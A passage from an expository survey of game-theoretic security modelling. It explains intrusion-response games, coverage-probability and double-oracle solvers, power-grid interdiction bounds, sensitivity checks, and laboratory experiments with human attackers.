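For example, with θ₁ = 3 and θ₂ = 0.6, the defender should respond when the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.15, because 0.2 + 3 × 0.15 = 0.65, which is more than 0.6. To time responses well, the defender now has to find only two numbers for each zone and response, instead of a separate decision for every belief. Alert data from an emulated copy of the network satisfied the condition on alert counts almost everywhere.

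### What the split leaves out

Hammar and Stadler write that their assumptions often hold in practice, but the assumptions exclude much of what makes intrusions hard to model. In their model, each node's state changes independently, so an attacker who controls the web server is no closer to controlling the database behind it. The harm from losing a server and its backup together is no greater than the sum of the harms from losing each one. Both players can act on every node at once, so the defender never has to choose between two urgent repairs, whereas the operators in Zonouz's power grid do.

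The assumption that every response removes the attacker completely is also strong. In the file-server game, isolating the server leaves the stolen password valid.

Even the test network doesn't fully satisfy the conditions. Hammar and Stadler ignore redundant links in one zone so that the nodes form a tree. They also list several switches under more than one workflow. The proof therefore applies to an idealised version of the network.

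### Learning strategies for the separate games

Even a single node's game is too hard to solve exactly, so Hammar and Stadler use a learning algorithm called Decompositional Fictitious Self-Play. It repeats four steps:

1. For each node, it looks for the best response of each player to the other's current strategy. It calculates the defender's choice of response directly and finds the thresholds by trial and error in simulation. For the attacker it uses a standard reinforcement learning method, proximal policy optimisation.
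2. It combines the results for the nodes into one strategy for each player.
3. It averages these strategies with the players' earlier ones.
4. It estimates how much the players could gain by switching to a best response, and stops when this *exploitability* is small enough.

The algorithm can work on all the nodes in parallel, so doubling the number of processors roughly doubles the size of the network it can handle. Without the split, doubling the processors would allow only a slightly larger network.

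Hammar and Stadler first tested the method against an attacker with a fixed strategy. With the full split, the defender learned to do almost as well as a defender who knew the attacker's actions in advance. The defender did not reach that level in the time available when the game was split only into workflows or not split at all.

They then let both sides learn. The estimated exploitability fell to a low level much faster than with neural fictitious self-play, a widely used method that they ran without splitting the game. The learned defence improved as the attacker adapted, while two simpler defences, choosing actions at random and shutting down a node after any alert, got worse. The learned strategies did about as well in the emulated network as in the simulator.

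The low exploitability is good evidence that the algorithm nearly solves the game it was given, but weaker evidence about the original problem. The algorithm estimates exploitability using approximate best responses, so a better attacker might gain more. The model also leaves out links between nodes, so an attacker inside it can't exploit them.

When such links matter, a modeller can use influence-based abstraction, which removes part of the network but keeps a prediction of how that part affects the rest. *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction* (2020) studies the error this causes. Most other guarantees require merged states to have similar transition probabilities, which they rarely do when a whole part of the system is removed. Influence-based abstraction avoids this requirement, but its prediction depends on how the players behave in the removed part. An attacker who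 changes his behaviour there can make the prediction wrong.

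## Solving large games without listing every strategy

A modeller can also keep the full game without writing it out. Many of the 1.7 × 10^13 deployments of ten teams on 100 sites differ only in ways that don't affect the damage, and a good strategy uses just a few deployments.

### Coverage probabilities

Suppose a team can guard only one of three sites at a time: a refinery worth 100, a bridge worth 60 and a depot worth 30. The attacker hits one site and destroys it unless the team is there. If the team always guards the same site, its best choice is the refinery, and the worst case is losing the bridge, for damage of 60. If the team instead guards the refinery with probability 0.625 and the bridge with probability 0.375, the expected damage is 100 × 0.375 = 37.5 at the refinery, 60 × 0.625 = 37.5 at the bridge and 30 at the depot. The expected damage is therefore at most 37.5, whichever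 site the attacker chooses. The team can leave the depot unguarded because an attack there does less expected damage than an attack on either of the other sites.

The *coverage probability* of a site is the total probability of all the deployments that put a team there. If the damage depends only on which site the attacker hits and whether a team is present, the coverage probabilities determine the expected damage, and the solver can ignore the deployments behind them. For m teams and sites worth Dₖ, the defender solves

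minimise v, subject to: Dₖ(1 − cₖ) ≤ v for every site k, and the sum of all cₖ ≤ m,

where each cₖ is between 0 and 1. Ten teams on 100 sites now need 101 unknowns.

*Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) uses coverage probabilities for Stackelberg games in which each side has its own payoffs. One of its algorithms, ORIGAMI, applies when guarding a site always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. It adds coverage to the site most attractive to the attacker until the next site is equally attractive, then continues with both.

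In the example, coverage of 0.4 lowers the expected damage at the refinery to 60. Lowering it to 30 at both sites would require coverage of 0.7 at the refinery and 0.5 at the bridge, which is more than one team can provide. ORIGAMI therefore divides the remaining 0.6 so that the two sites stay equally attractive. The refinery gets 0.225 and the bridge 0.375, which gives the probabilities above.

With five teams and 20 sites, a solver that listed all 15,504 deployments took an average of 4.68 minutes, while the first of Kiekintveld and colleagues' compact programs took 0.002 seconds. The same program solved games with 25 teams and 3,000 sites, which have more than 10^60 deployments, in 13.3 minutes. ORIGAMI solved these in seconds, and in a single trial it solved a game with 10,000 teams and a million sites in 1.51 hours.

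The defender still has to turn coverage probabilities into actual deployments. If two teams have to cover four sites with probabilities 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the defender can lay segments of these lengths end to end on a line of length 2 and draw a random point between 0 and 1. One team goes to the site whose segment contains that point, and the other goes to the site whose segment contains the point exactly 1 further along. The teams then cover sites 1 and 2 with probability 0.4, sites 1 and 3 with probability 0.4, and sites 2 and 4 with probability 0.2. They never go to the same site, because no segment is longer than 1. This method works for any coverage probabilities that add up to the number of teams, provided that every team can go to every site.

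### When coverage probabilities are not enough

Air marshals can't choose how often to cover each flight independently, because they have to fly complete tours. Suppose one marshal can fly either a tour with flights 1 and 2 or one with flights 2 and 3. No schedule can then cover flights 1 and 3 half the time each without also covering flight 2.

The solver can include such tours by giving each one a probability, but the answer may still be impossible to carry out. Suppose two marshals have four tours to choose from, covering flights {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {1, 3} and {4, 5}. If each tour has a probability of 0.5, the probabilities add up to 2, the number of marshals. Flights 1, 2 and 3 are each on two tours, so their coverage seems to be 1, and the coverage of flights 4 and 5 seems to be 0.5. But covering flights 1, 2 and 3 every day takes both marshals, which leaves nobody for flights 4 and 5.

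Kiekintveld and colleagues traced this problem to odd cycles, such as the three tours that link flights 1, 2 and 3. They left the general case to later work, but reported that simple heuristics came close to optimal coverage on realistic air marshal data.

Coverage probabilities are also not enough when the damage depends on several sites at once. Suppose an attacker's route uses two roads, and the police have a checkpoint on each road half the time. They always catch him if they block exactly one road each day, but he gets through half the time if they block both roads on the same days. The coverage probabilities are the same in both cases, so the solver has to work with whole deployments again.

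### Double oracle

*A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs* (Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues, 2011) studies this kind of problem for the checkpoints that the Mumbai police set up after the 2008 attacks. Both sides in such games have a great many options. Even on a grid of ten blocks by ten, an attacker can choose among 184,756 shortest routes between opposite corners, and the police have about 6 × 10^16 ways to place ten checkpoints on the 220 road segments.

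The *double oracle* method starts with a few options for each side and adds others only when they would improve a player's result. An *oracle* here is a routine that finds a player's best response. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, developed the method for a robot that has to cross a building while an opponent hides sensors in it. In the terms used here, the steps are:

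1. Choose a few responses and a few attacks.
2. Solve the small table that contains only these, which gives a mixed strategy for each side.
3. Search the full attack set for the attacker's best response to the defender's mixed strategy, and the full response set for the defender's best response to the attacker's.
4. Add these options to the table and return to step 2. Stop if neither is new.

Each round also gives two bounds on the value of the full game. The attacker's best response gives the most damage possible against the defender's current strategy, which is an upper bound. The defender's best response gives the least damage possible against the attacker's current strategy, which is a lower bound. The solver keeps the lowest upper bound and the highest lower bound found so far, and can stop early once they are close enough.

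The table shows the rounds for the three-site example, starting with the team at the refinery and an attack on the refinery.

| Round | Sites the team may guard | Sites the attacker may hit | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | refinery | refinery | 0 | 60 |
| **2** | refinery | refinery, bridge | 0 | 60 |
| **3** | refinery, bridge | refinery, bridge | 37.5 | 37.5 |

In the first round, the attacker's best response to a team at the refinery is to hit the bridge, so the solver adds that attack. In the second round, the defender's best response to an attack on the bridge is to guard it. The bounds are then equal, and the solver stops without adding the depot to either list.

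Every round before the last adds at least one option, so the method always finishes. In the worst case it lists every option, but it usually needs far fewer. McMahan and colleagues found that their algorithms were at least ten times faster than solving the robot's linear program directly.

If one side has few options, the solver can list them all and use an oracle only for the other side. This works for the robot if its opponent has a single sensor and a handful of places to put it. With two sensors and 100 places, the opponent has 4,950 combinations, and McMahan and colleagues recommend using an oracle for each side. *Solving Zero-Sum Games Using Best-Response Oracles with Applications to Search Games* gives efficient algorithms for games where only one side has many options, and they work even with an approximate oracle.

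Double oracle can also handle games with several moves and hidden information, most of which have too many complete plans to list. In *Iterative Algorithm for Solving Two-player Zero-sum Extensive-form Games with Imperfect Information*, Bošanský, Kiekintveld and colleagues start with a few sequences of moves and use best responses to add more.

### When the best response is hard to find

Double oracle avoids listing every strategy, but each round still requires searching all of them for a best response. This is easy for the robot because, given the probability of each sensor placement, finding the least visible path is an ordinary route-planning problem. In Shakarian and colleagues' power-grid game, however, finding the attacker's best response is NP-complete.

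In most rounds, the solver doesn't need an exact best response, because any option that improves a player's result is worth adding. It can use a quick approximate search until that search stops finding improvements, and then run an exact one. The exact search is still necessary because the approximate one can miss improvements.

An approximate search for the attacker's best response is more dangerous than one for the defender's. If the search misses the worst attack, the calculated upper bound is too low, and the defender expects less damage than the attacker can do. If the search misses the defender's best response, the lower bound may be too high and the solver may stop although a better defence exists, but the upper bound on the damage under the current defence is still valid.

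### Splitting the power-grid problem in two

Salmeron and colleagues had earlier written their interdiction model of a power grid as a single integer program that combined the attacker's and the operator's decisions. Solving it took up to three minutes for a grid with 48 *buses*, the junctions where lines, generators and customers connect. For a grid with thousands of buses, the program was too large to fit in a computer's memory.

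Their 2009 method is a variant of *Benders decomposition*, a technique from the 1960s that McMahan and colleagues also build on. The method alternates between a *master problem*, whose solution is a candidate attack, and a *subproblem*, which calculates how the operator would respond and how much damage would remain. That damage is a lower bound on the worst case, because the attacker can achieve it.

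Solving the subproblem also shows how much power each surviving component carries. After each test, the solver uses these flows to put an upper bound on the damage from every other attack. Compared with the attack just tested, destroying an additional line can cut off at most the power that was flowing through it, and sparing a component can't increase the damage. Solving the master problem then gives the attack with the highest remaining bound, which is also an upper bound on the worst-case damage.

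For example, suppose a town needs 100 megawatts and has three lines, with capacities of 60 in the north, 50 in the east and 40 in the south. The attacker can cut one line. Before any attack, the operator sends 60 through the north line and 40 through the east line. Cutting the north line can therefore cause a shortage of at most 60, cutting the east line at most 40, and cutting the south line none.

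| Attack tested | Shortage | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| **Cut the north line** | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| **Cut the east line** | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The solver tests the north line first because its limit is highest. The other two lines can carry 90 between them, so cutting the north line causes a shortage of only 10. Of the remaining lines, the east line has the highest limit, 40, but cutting it causes no shortage. The solver then stops without testing the south line, because cutting that line can't cause a shortage of more than 10.

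Salmeron and colleagues set these limits using the full flow through each component. Ordinary Benders decomposition would use the operator's prices, meaning the cost of losing one more megawatt of capacity on each line. These prices can be far too low. Losing one megawatt on the north line costs nothing while the other lines have spare capacity, but losing all 60 leaves the town short of power.

They tested the method on a regional grid in the United States with about 5,000 buses, 6,000 lines and 500 generators, using a 2 GHz laptop. They stopped each run after an hour, or earlier if the bounds came within 1% of each other. The method's advantage is that it can handle large grids at all. It isn't much faster on small grids, where it took up to 170 seconds.

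When the attacker wanted to maximise the total energy lost before repairs were complete, every run reached the 1% target. When he wanted the largest shortage at peak demand, the bounds were still 6.5% apart on average after an hour, and 10.9% at worst. The total-energy version is easier because the attacker can ignore the lines, which the operator can repair quickly. His aim also changed what he attacked. With enough resources for five substations, the attacker maximising total energy lost destroyed five substations and cut off 1,095 gigawatt-hours. With the same resources, the attacker maximising the peak shortage hit six lines, three buses and one substation. This made the peak shortage about a third larger than in the first attack, but the total energy lost was only 232 gigawatt-hours.

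### An assumption that can fail

The upper bound is valid only if destroying components never cuts off more power than they were carrying and restoring a component never increases the shortage. Salmeron and colleagues give a counterexample to each condition, although both sound obvious.

A generator producing 1,250 megawatts can relieve a heavily loaded line by pushing power against the main flow. If an attacker destroys the generator, the line reaches its limit and other generators have to reduce their output too. Customers can then lose more than 1,250 megawatts.

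The other counterexample has two parallel lines with the same electrical properties but different capacities, 10 and 100 megawatts. The larger line alone can carry 100 megawatts, but if the smaller line comes back into service, the power divides equally between them. The smaller line reaches its limit at 10 megawatts, so together they can carry only 20.

If the assumption fails, an upper bound may be too low and the solver may discard the worst attack. Salmeron and colleagues checked for this over thousands of rounds and never found an attack that did more damage than the bound allowed. This is reassuring but incomplete evidence, because the solver would never have tested an attack that a faulty bound had ruled out. The results on the small test grid are better evidence, since they matched those of exact methods that don't need the assumption.

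Salmeron and colleagues tried a stronger version of the assumption by multiplying all the limits by a factor below 1, as if destroying a component could cut off only part of the power it carried. In their main total-energy case, this gave the same worst attack in about a tenth of the time. But if the factor is too small, the bounds become wrong, and the modeller may not be able to tell.

### Adding the defender's decision

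Solving a three-level model also requires finding the best defence. One way is to add a further alternation, in which the solver keeps a list of attacks, finds the best defence against that list, and then searches for the worst attack on that defence. The damage from that attack is an upper bound on what the defender has to accept. The least damage the defender can achieve against the list is a lower bound, because the real attacker has more options than the list contains.

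In the example with three lines, suppose the attacker can now cut two lines and the defender can harden one beforehand. The solver starts by hardening the south line.

| Line hardened | Worst attack | Shortage | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **South** | north and east | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| **North** | east and south | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| **East** | north and south | 50 | 40 | 40 |

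The lower bound in each row includes the attack just found. After three rounds the bounds meet, so the defender should harden the north line and accept a possible shortage of 40.

The worst attacks in the second column are hard to compute because each requires solving a complete two-level problem. This took Salmeron and colleagues up to an hour on the regional grid, and a grid with thousands of components may need very many rounds. They wrote in 2009 that they couldn't yet solve three-level models at the scale of real transmission systems. They suggested that a power company draw up several affordable defence plans and use the two-level model to compare them. This ranks the listed plans reliably but doesn't show whether a better plan exists.

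By 2014, Alderson and colleagues had solved a full three-level model of a real power system, so such models are no longer limited to small test grids.

If the solver stops the two-level problem early, it has to pass on the upper bound, not the shortage from the worst attack found so far. Suppose the worst attack found against a defence causes a shortage of 40, but the upper bound is 44. The defender can be sure only that the shortage won't exceed 44.

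### What two recent solvers guarantee

*Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (Mutzari, Deb and colleagues, 2025) combines coverage probabilities with decomposition. Attack drones fly across a city and strike several targets, while defence drones try to intercept them. The defender learns where an attack drone is once it has struck, but the attacker can't see the defence drones.

The S2D2 algorithm divides the city into neighbourhoods and solves a game in each one with one drone on each side, for several values of the probability that a defence drone is present. It then treats each neighbourhood as a single site and finds the best coverage probabilities for all of them. The tests covered 80 cities, with road maps of about 2,200 to 277,000 nodes, and the largest city took 3.5 hours on one processor.

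S2D2 has a proved limit on its error if the city divides up neatly enough. With A attack drones that can each strike P times, the limit is

2APδ + 2ε′,

where δ is the value below which the algorithm ignores a target and ε′ is the error in the games within neighbourhoods. With four attack drones and four strikes each, the first term is 32δ, so ignoring targets worth 1 or less can cost up to 32.

The conditions for this guarantee are strict. A drone must not have enough battery power to fly into another neighbourhood and reach a valuable target there. A single attack drone must be able to reach nearly everything valuable in its own neighbourhood if that neighbourhood is undefended. A defence drone must stop almost all of the damage. With 32 neighbourhoods, the number in most of the tests, the attacker must gain less in a defended neighbourhood than about 0.15% of what he would gain in an undefended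 one.

If S2D2 finds no suitable division, it groups the nodes by a standard clustering method and returns a strategy without an error limit. Mutzari and colleagues therefore use tests to assess how well it performs. With randomly assigned target values, the defender's expected loss was on average 2.84 times as high under a simple greedy defence as under S2D2. In tests on six cities with values set by security experts, the greedy defence at first did better in one, but S2D2 did better in all six after a finer calculation.

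These tests are good evidence for choosing S2D2 over the greedy defence, but they don't show how close it is to the best possible defence. The attacks also came from S2D2's own approximate attacker, so a better attacker might do more damage. Run time also puts a practical limit on flight length. In one city, it rose from about 17 minutes to 66 when the drones' range increased from seven moves to eight.

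In *MLN-EIGS*, Samanta, Kimura and colleagues (2026) apply double oracle to police cars trying to intercept a fleeing criminal. They copy the road map once for each time step, so that a route through the copies shows where the criminal is at each step. If the police are at a given place and time with probability P, that point gets a weight of −log(1 − P). Adding these weights along a route is equivalent to multiplying the chances of escape at each point, so the criminal's best route is the one with the smallest total weight, which a standard shortest-path algorithm finds quickly.

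The best response for the police is much harder to find. Samanta and colleagues prove that a closely related problem, finding a patrol that crosses every route on a list within a time limit, is NP-complete. They use a greedy rule that sends a car to the nearest point on any escape route it hasn't yet crossed, but they don't prove a bound on the rule's error.

This would be the safer kind of approximation if the attacker's search were exact, but that search is exact only when interceptions at different points are independent, and a patrol plan usually makes them dependent. Suppose the police use a certain plan half the time, and under that plan they meet the criminal at two points on his route. They catch him half the time, but the formula gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%, so the solver can overstate the protection.

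Samanta and colleagues tested their method against an exact one in 25 cases on a road network in central Kolkata with 461 nodes. The results can be compared in 12 of these cases. In seven of the 12, both methods gave the same probability of catching the criminal. At worst, the new method gave 0.615 where the exact one gave 1. The new method took 0.3 to 3.2 seconds and the exact one took 2 to 15, so the exact method was already fast enough for a network of this size.

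The results are also inconsistent. Two cases with identical inputs have probabilities of 0.615 and 1, and another pair with identical inputs has 1 and 0.792. In the 13 remaining cases, Samanta and colleagues say that the criminal has no route to an exit within the time limit, so the chance of catching him or preventing his escape should be 1, yet their method puts it as low as 0.396. The method's speed is promising, but these results don't establish how good its patrols are.

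### Reading the gap between the bounds

The *optimality gap* is the difference between the upper and lower bounds, usually expressed as a percentage. In the regional grid's worst run, the solver found an attack that cut off nearly 8.4 gigawatts at peak demand, and the gap was 10.9%. Another attack might therefore cut off roughly one gigawatt more. A planner who wants a guarantee should use the upper bound, even though no known attack reaches it.

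When the solver is choosing a defence, the upper bound is the damage to prepare for. The lower bound limits how far a better defence could reduce that damage, so it helps the defender decide whether to run the solver for longer. The defender can stop if the bounds are 95 and 100, but if they are 20 and 100, the current defence might be excellent or very poor.

A heuristic that returns only a strategy leaves both questions open. If it beats another heuristic, it is the better of the two, but both may be far from the optimum. Matching an exact method on small games is stronger evidence, though the errors may grow in larger games.

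If the heuristic doesn't provide bounds, the modeller can often calculate them afterwards. An exact search for the attacker's best response to the proposed defence gives an upper bound. For a lower bound, the modeller can choose any mixed strategy for the attacker and calculate the defender's best response to it. Dropping some of the restrictions on the defender also gives a lower bound. In the air marshal example, the coverage probabilities would still give a valid lower bound even if no real schedule could achieve them.

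Suppose a heuristic proposes guarding the refinery and the bridge with probability 0.5 each. The attacker's best response is to hit the refinery, which gives an upper bound of 50. If the modeller guesses that the attacker hits the two targets equally often, the defender's best response is to guard the refinery, which gives a lower bound of 30, so the proposal is at most 20 worse than the best strategy. If the modeller instead tries an attacker who hits the refinery with probability 0.375 and the bridge otherwise, the lower bound rises to 37.5, so the proposal is at most 12.5 worse.

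## Testing whether the model can be relied on

When the upper and lower bounds meet, the solver has solved the modeller's game, but the modeller may still be wrong about the damage, the attacker's resources, the order of moves or the list of attacks. The modeller can check each of these assumptions by changing it and solving the game again. This takes only computing time, so it makes sense to do it before testing the defence against people or on a running network.

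### Varying the damage figures

Sinha and colleagues point out that the parameters of a security game are never known with certainty. The modeller therefore needs to know how large an error would change the advice. In the file-server table, isolating the server has a worst case of 80 and resetting the credentials has a worst case of 90. If the first figure is 5 too low and the second is 5 too high, the two responses tie. Both errors are about 6%, and few companies could estimate the cost of stolen records that accurately.

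A change in the advice does little harm if the two responses are almost equally good. Suppose every entry in the table is within e of the true figure. Each response's calculated worst case is then within e of its true one. The chosen response has the lowest calculated worst case, so its true worst case is at most 2e above that of the best response. The same limit applies to mixed strategies.

The comparison with watching and doing nothing matters more. Watching has a worst case of 100, 20 more than isolating, so isolating is sure to have the lower worst case only if every figure is within 10 of the truth. If an administrator can't estimate the damage that closely, the table doesn't show that acting is better than watching, and he should stop using it until he has better figures.

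Stackelberg strategies can be far more sensitive. Against the intruder who only wants money, the administrator isolates with probability 0.66, so that encryption earns the intruder 20.4 and copying earns him 19.8. If a ransom is worth 58 to him instead of 60, encryption earns only 19.7, so he copies the records instead and the expected damage rises from 43.8 to 63. An error of about 3% in the ransom's value therefore leaves the administrator worse off than the min-max mixture would, which keeps the expected damage to at most 55.

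Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, prove that this kind of fragility is normal. If the defender's payoffs come from any continuous probability distribution, then with probability one the best commitment is either a pure strategy or an unstable mixed strategy. "Unstable" means the attacker has another reply that is just as good for him but worse for the defender. The result does not apply to zero-sum games, because replies that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender.

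The defender can gain some safety by moving away from the point of indifference. If the administrator isolates with probability 0.6, the expected damage is 48 instead of 43.8, but the intruder still prefers encryption as long as a ransom is worth more than 45 to him. If the ransom could plausibly be worth less, the administrator should go back to the min-max mixture.

### Varying the attacker's resources

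Brown and colleagues recommend solving the model for a range of attacker resources, because the defender may be guessing at the true level. This also shows which defences depend on the guess. In their model of the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, security zones around the storage sites preserve three-quarters of the capacity whatever else the attacker destroys. Another option is to protect a "backbone" of components that connects the storage sites to the rest of the network, where there are many alternative routes. The attacker then has to destroy at least seven other components before the output falls below half. Only the backbone plan depends on an estimate of the attacker's strength, so a planner who knows little about the attacker has a good reason to prefer the security zones.

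Sometimes the best defense is the same at every level of attacker strength. In the town with three power lines, hardening the north line is best whether the attacker can cut one line or two.

A plan fails this check if the damage jumps when the attacker has slightly more than the assumed budget. Suppose one defence limits the damage to 10 against three saboteurs but allows 90 against four, while another allows 20 against three and 25 against four. Without good evidence that there will be only three, the planner should reject the first defence and shouldn't quote 10 as a limit on the damage.

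### Changing the order of moves

The Response and Recovery Engine plans for an attacker who gets one move after each response. Zonouz compared it with a fixed-rule system that answers each alert with the lowest-cost response that clears it, using a simulated attacker who always takes the most harmful action available. When the attacker got one move per response, the engine's cost was never higher than the fixed rules', as expected, because it had optimised its responses for that game. When the attacker got two, the engine's cost was higher from 5 of the 64 starting states, because it was still planning for one. Zonouz doesn't report how much higher the cost was in those five, or how much the engine saved in the others.

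Planning for too few moves can reverse the model's recommendation, as the two-component example shows. The attacker holds A, and restarting it costs 3. The damage is 6 if he ends up with only B and 20 if he ends up with both.

| | Attacker moves once | Attacker moves twice |
|---|---|---|
| **Restart A** | 3 + 6 = 9 | 3 + 20 = 23 |
| **Wait** | 20 | 20 |

With two moves, the attacker takes B and then retakes A. Waiting is now the better response, because the restart achieves nothing and adds 3 to the defender's loss.

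Zonouz's guarantee that the attacker can't cause more damage than the engine predicts also relies on the players alternating. In the example, the guarantee fails when the attacker moves twice, since a defender who restarts A expects total damage of 9 and suffers 23. Losing to fixed rules in five states doesn't directly contradict the guarantee, because it compares the damage with a prediction, not with another system. The prediction can therefore fail even where no response would have done better. If the attacker starts with neither component, the one-move model predicts damage of 6, but with two moves he takes both and causes 20.

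An occasional extra move by the attacker doesn't necessarily change the best response. If the attacker gets a second move with probability q, the expected loss is 9 + 14q from restarting A and 20 from waiting, so restarting is better unless q is above 11/14, or about 79%. The administrator can estimate q from logs of past incidents by counting how often intruders acted twice before a response took effect. In the Illinois incident that Chung describes, the intruder downloaded malware and tried to take control of the machine a minute later, so a response that took two minutes would have come after both steps. If the estimate is above the threshold, the administrator should stop using the engine's recommendations and rebuild the model with two attacker moves per round.

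The defender may also be wrong about what the attacker can see. In *A Formal and Deployable Gaming Operation to Defend IT/OT Networks*, Pal, Bluestein and colleagues (2025) object to models of industrial networks in which the defender moves first and the attacker responds with the most damaging attack. They argue that each side invests in the machines it considers critical without knowing the other's choice, and that there is no evidence that attackers want to maximise damage. In their model, both sides invest at the same time, and whichever side spends more on a machine controls it. At equilibrium, the attacker spends everything on one machine chosen at random, while the defender spreads protection over all of them.

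The evidence comes from industry reports and conversations with companies, so outsiders can't easily check it. The objection about motives doesn't affect a min-max limit, which holds whatever the attacker wants. The objection about timing is more serious because timing can change the best defence.

The defender can test this by evaluating each strategy under the other order of moves. In the example with the refinery (worth 100), the bridge (60) and the depot (30), always guarding the refinery limits the damage to 60. Guarding the refinery with probability 0.625 and the bridge otherwise lowers the expected damage to 37.5 if the attacker can't see where the team is. If the attacker can see the team, the expected damage from randomising is 0.625 × 60 + 0.375 × 100 = 75. Randomising is therefore better only if the chance that the attacker can see the team is below 60%. A defender who can't tell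 whether it is below 60% shouldn't rely on the 37.5 figure.

### Adding attacks the model omitted

When the modeller asks people who know the system how they would beat the recommended response, he doesn't need to fill in a whole column for every attack they suggest. If a new attack does no more damage against that response than the current min-max damage, the response is still optimal and the limit on damage still holds, because adding an attack can't reduce the worst-case damage under any other response.

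For an administrator who isolates the server, the model's limit on damage is 80. Suppose a colleague points out that the intruder could use the stolen password to send false invoices. If these would do 60 in damage even after isolation, the advice doesn't change, because 60 is below the limit. If they would do 95, the administrator has to estimate their damage under the other responses too and solve the table again. If people keep finding attacks that exceed the limit, the attack set is too small, and the administrator should stop presenting the limit as a worst case.

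By 2006, Brown and colleagues, along with others, had produced about 70 case studies in which a "red team" played the attacker against a real infrastructure system. In their own exercises, military officers studying at the Naval Postgraduate School collected data only from public sources, then built and solved a model with advice from the researchers.

A given number of attackers could often do more damage, or less, than the researchers would have predicted. The best attacks sometimes avoided the components that look most critical when one considers single failures. Road networks were very robust, while fuel pipelines and storage were very fragile. Efficient supply chains were fragile too, because a company that has removed every spare route depends on each remaining one. Adding a few alternative shipping routes could fix this cheaply, whereas hardening other infrastructure can be expensive.

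Brown and colleagues also warn against judging vulnerability by a substitute measure, such as the number of connections at each point in a network. Such a measure leads to sensible defences only if the system is very simple or the attacker uses the same measure. They would trust a simplified model only after checking it against a detailed one.

The exercises are good evidence that outsiders can plan damaging attacks without secret information. They are weaker evidence of how much damage the attacks would do, since nobody carried them out and the figures come from the models. Even if a red team can't get good enough data to build the model, the system may still be unsafe, because a real attacker may have help from an insider.

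### Laboratory games with human attackers

A min-max strategy limits the damage from any attacker, but another strategy may do better against the attackers a defender actually faces. Researchers have tested this by paying people to play the attacker.

In *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) used an online game based on the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport. Three guards protected eight gates, and the player chose one gate to open. The screen showed the probability that each gate had a guard, the reward for opening it unguarded and the penalty for being caught. Players were paid 50 cents, plus or minus one cent for each point they gained or lost, and learned their results only at the end.

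The strategies differed in what they assumed about the attacker. Min-max assumes that he chooses the gate that is worst for the defender, and the perfectly rational model assumes that he chooses the one with the highest expected reward for himself. COBRA, which Pita and colleagues published in 2010, allows for an attacker who chooses a gate slightly worse than his best and who thinks probabilities are more equal than they are. According to Yang and colleagues, COBRA had previously done best in experiments with people.

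The *quantal response* model assumes that people choose better options more often, but not always. If gate i has an expected reward of Uᵢ, the attacker chooses it with probability

exp(λUᵢ) / sum over all gates k of exp(λUₖ).

At λ = 0 the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows he approaches perfect rationality. Yang and colleagues estimated λ at 0.76 from one set of players and 0.55 from another. With λ = 0.76 and three gates worth 3, 2 and 0 points on average, he chooses them with probabilities of about 64%, 30% and 7%.

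The main experiment used seven sets of payoffs and ten strategies, and between 80 and 91 people played each of the 70 resulting games. Three of the strategies used versions of quantal response. The table shows how often all three beat an alternative by a margin that was statistically significant at the 10% level or better.

| Alternative strategy | Sets of payoffs where all three did better |
|---|---|
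| **Min-max** | 7 of 7 |
| **Perfectly rational attacker** | 6 of 7 |
| **COBRA** | 5 of 7 |

These results are for the defender's average payoff. Judged by the worst payoff against any individual player, min-max was best in six of the seven sets. It therefore limited the worst case, as it is designed to, but its average payoff was worse.

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013) ran a larger set of experiments in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, with 547 people playing 11,102 games. They wanted to know whether modelling the attacker was worthwhile, because a robust method called MATCH had recently outperformed quantal response. MATCH limits the defender's loss from an attacker's mistake to a fixed multiple of the attacker's own loss from it, without predicting which mistakes the attacker will make.

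The new model keeps the quantal response formula but replaces the expected reward with a weighted sum of the chance of meeting a guard, the reward and the penalty. The fitted weights imply that raising the chance of meeting a guard by 10 percentage points deters players about as much as cutting the reward by 2.7 points. In separate data, the new model's predictions were statistically consistent with people's choices for 51% of the sets of payoffs, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response.

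Nguyen and colleagues then compared the new model with MATCH on 22 sets of payoffs. The table counts only statistically significant differences.

| Players and game | New model better | MATCH better | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Online workers, 8 targets** | 13 | 1 | 8 |
| **Intelligence experts, 8 targets** | 6 | 3 | 13 |
| **Online workers, 24 targets, old weights** | 8 | 3 | 11 |
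| **Online workers, 24 targets, new weights** | 11 | 1 | 10 |

The experts were current or former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit. They played more rationally than the online workers, with an estimated λ of 0.91 against 0.77, but were still far from perfectly rational. Against them, the new model beat the perfectly rational model in all 22 sets, significantly in 19. Its smaller lead over MATCH suggests that weights learned from one group of people carry over only partly to another. The results for 24 targets show the same problem when the size of the game changes. After MATCH was improved with the new model's own weights, the new model's lead among online workers also fell, to 5 sets against 3.

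### Does min-max waste protection?

These experiments support the criticism that min-max allocates protection to attacks people rarely choose. Suppose past attackers hit the refinery 20% of the time, the bridge 70% and the depot 10%. The min-max strategy then leads to average damage of 36.75. Always guarding the bridge reduces this to 0.2 × 100 + 0.1 × 30 = 23.

But an attacker can exploit such a forecast. Once he notices that the team never leaves the bridge, he can hit the refinery and cause damage of 100, compared with an expected 37.5 under min-max. A quantal response model is harder to exploit, because it gives every target some chance of attack and its predictions change with the protection. A plan based on it still gives a target less protection, though, if the model predicts that few people will attack there.

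The laboratory players found such weaknesses without trying to outwit a model. In one set of payoffs, COBRA guarded one gate at most 5% of the time because that gate offered a small reward and a large penalty. About 10% of players chose it anyway, and the defender lost 6 points each time they got through. A second experiment by Yang and colleagues tested 80 people on four sets of payoffs. In two of the sets, over 10% of players chose the gate that ordinary quantal response protected least, and a version that gave this gate more protection did significantly better in both.

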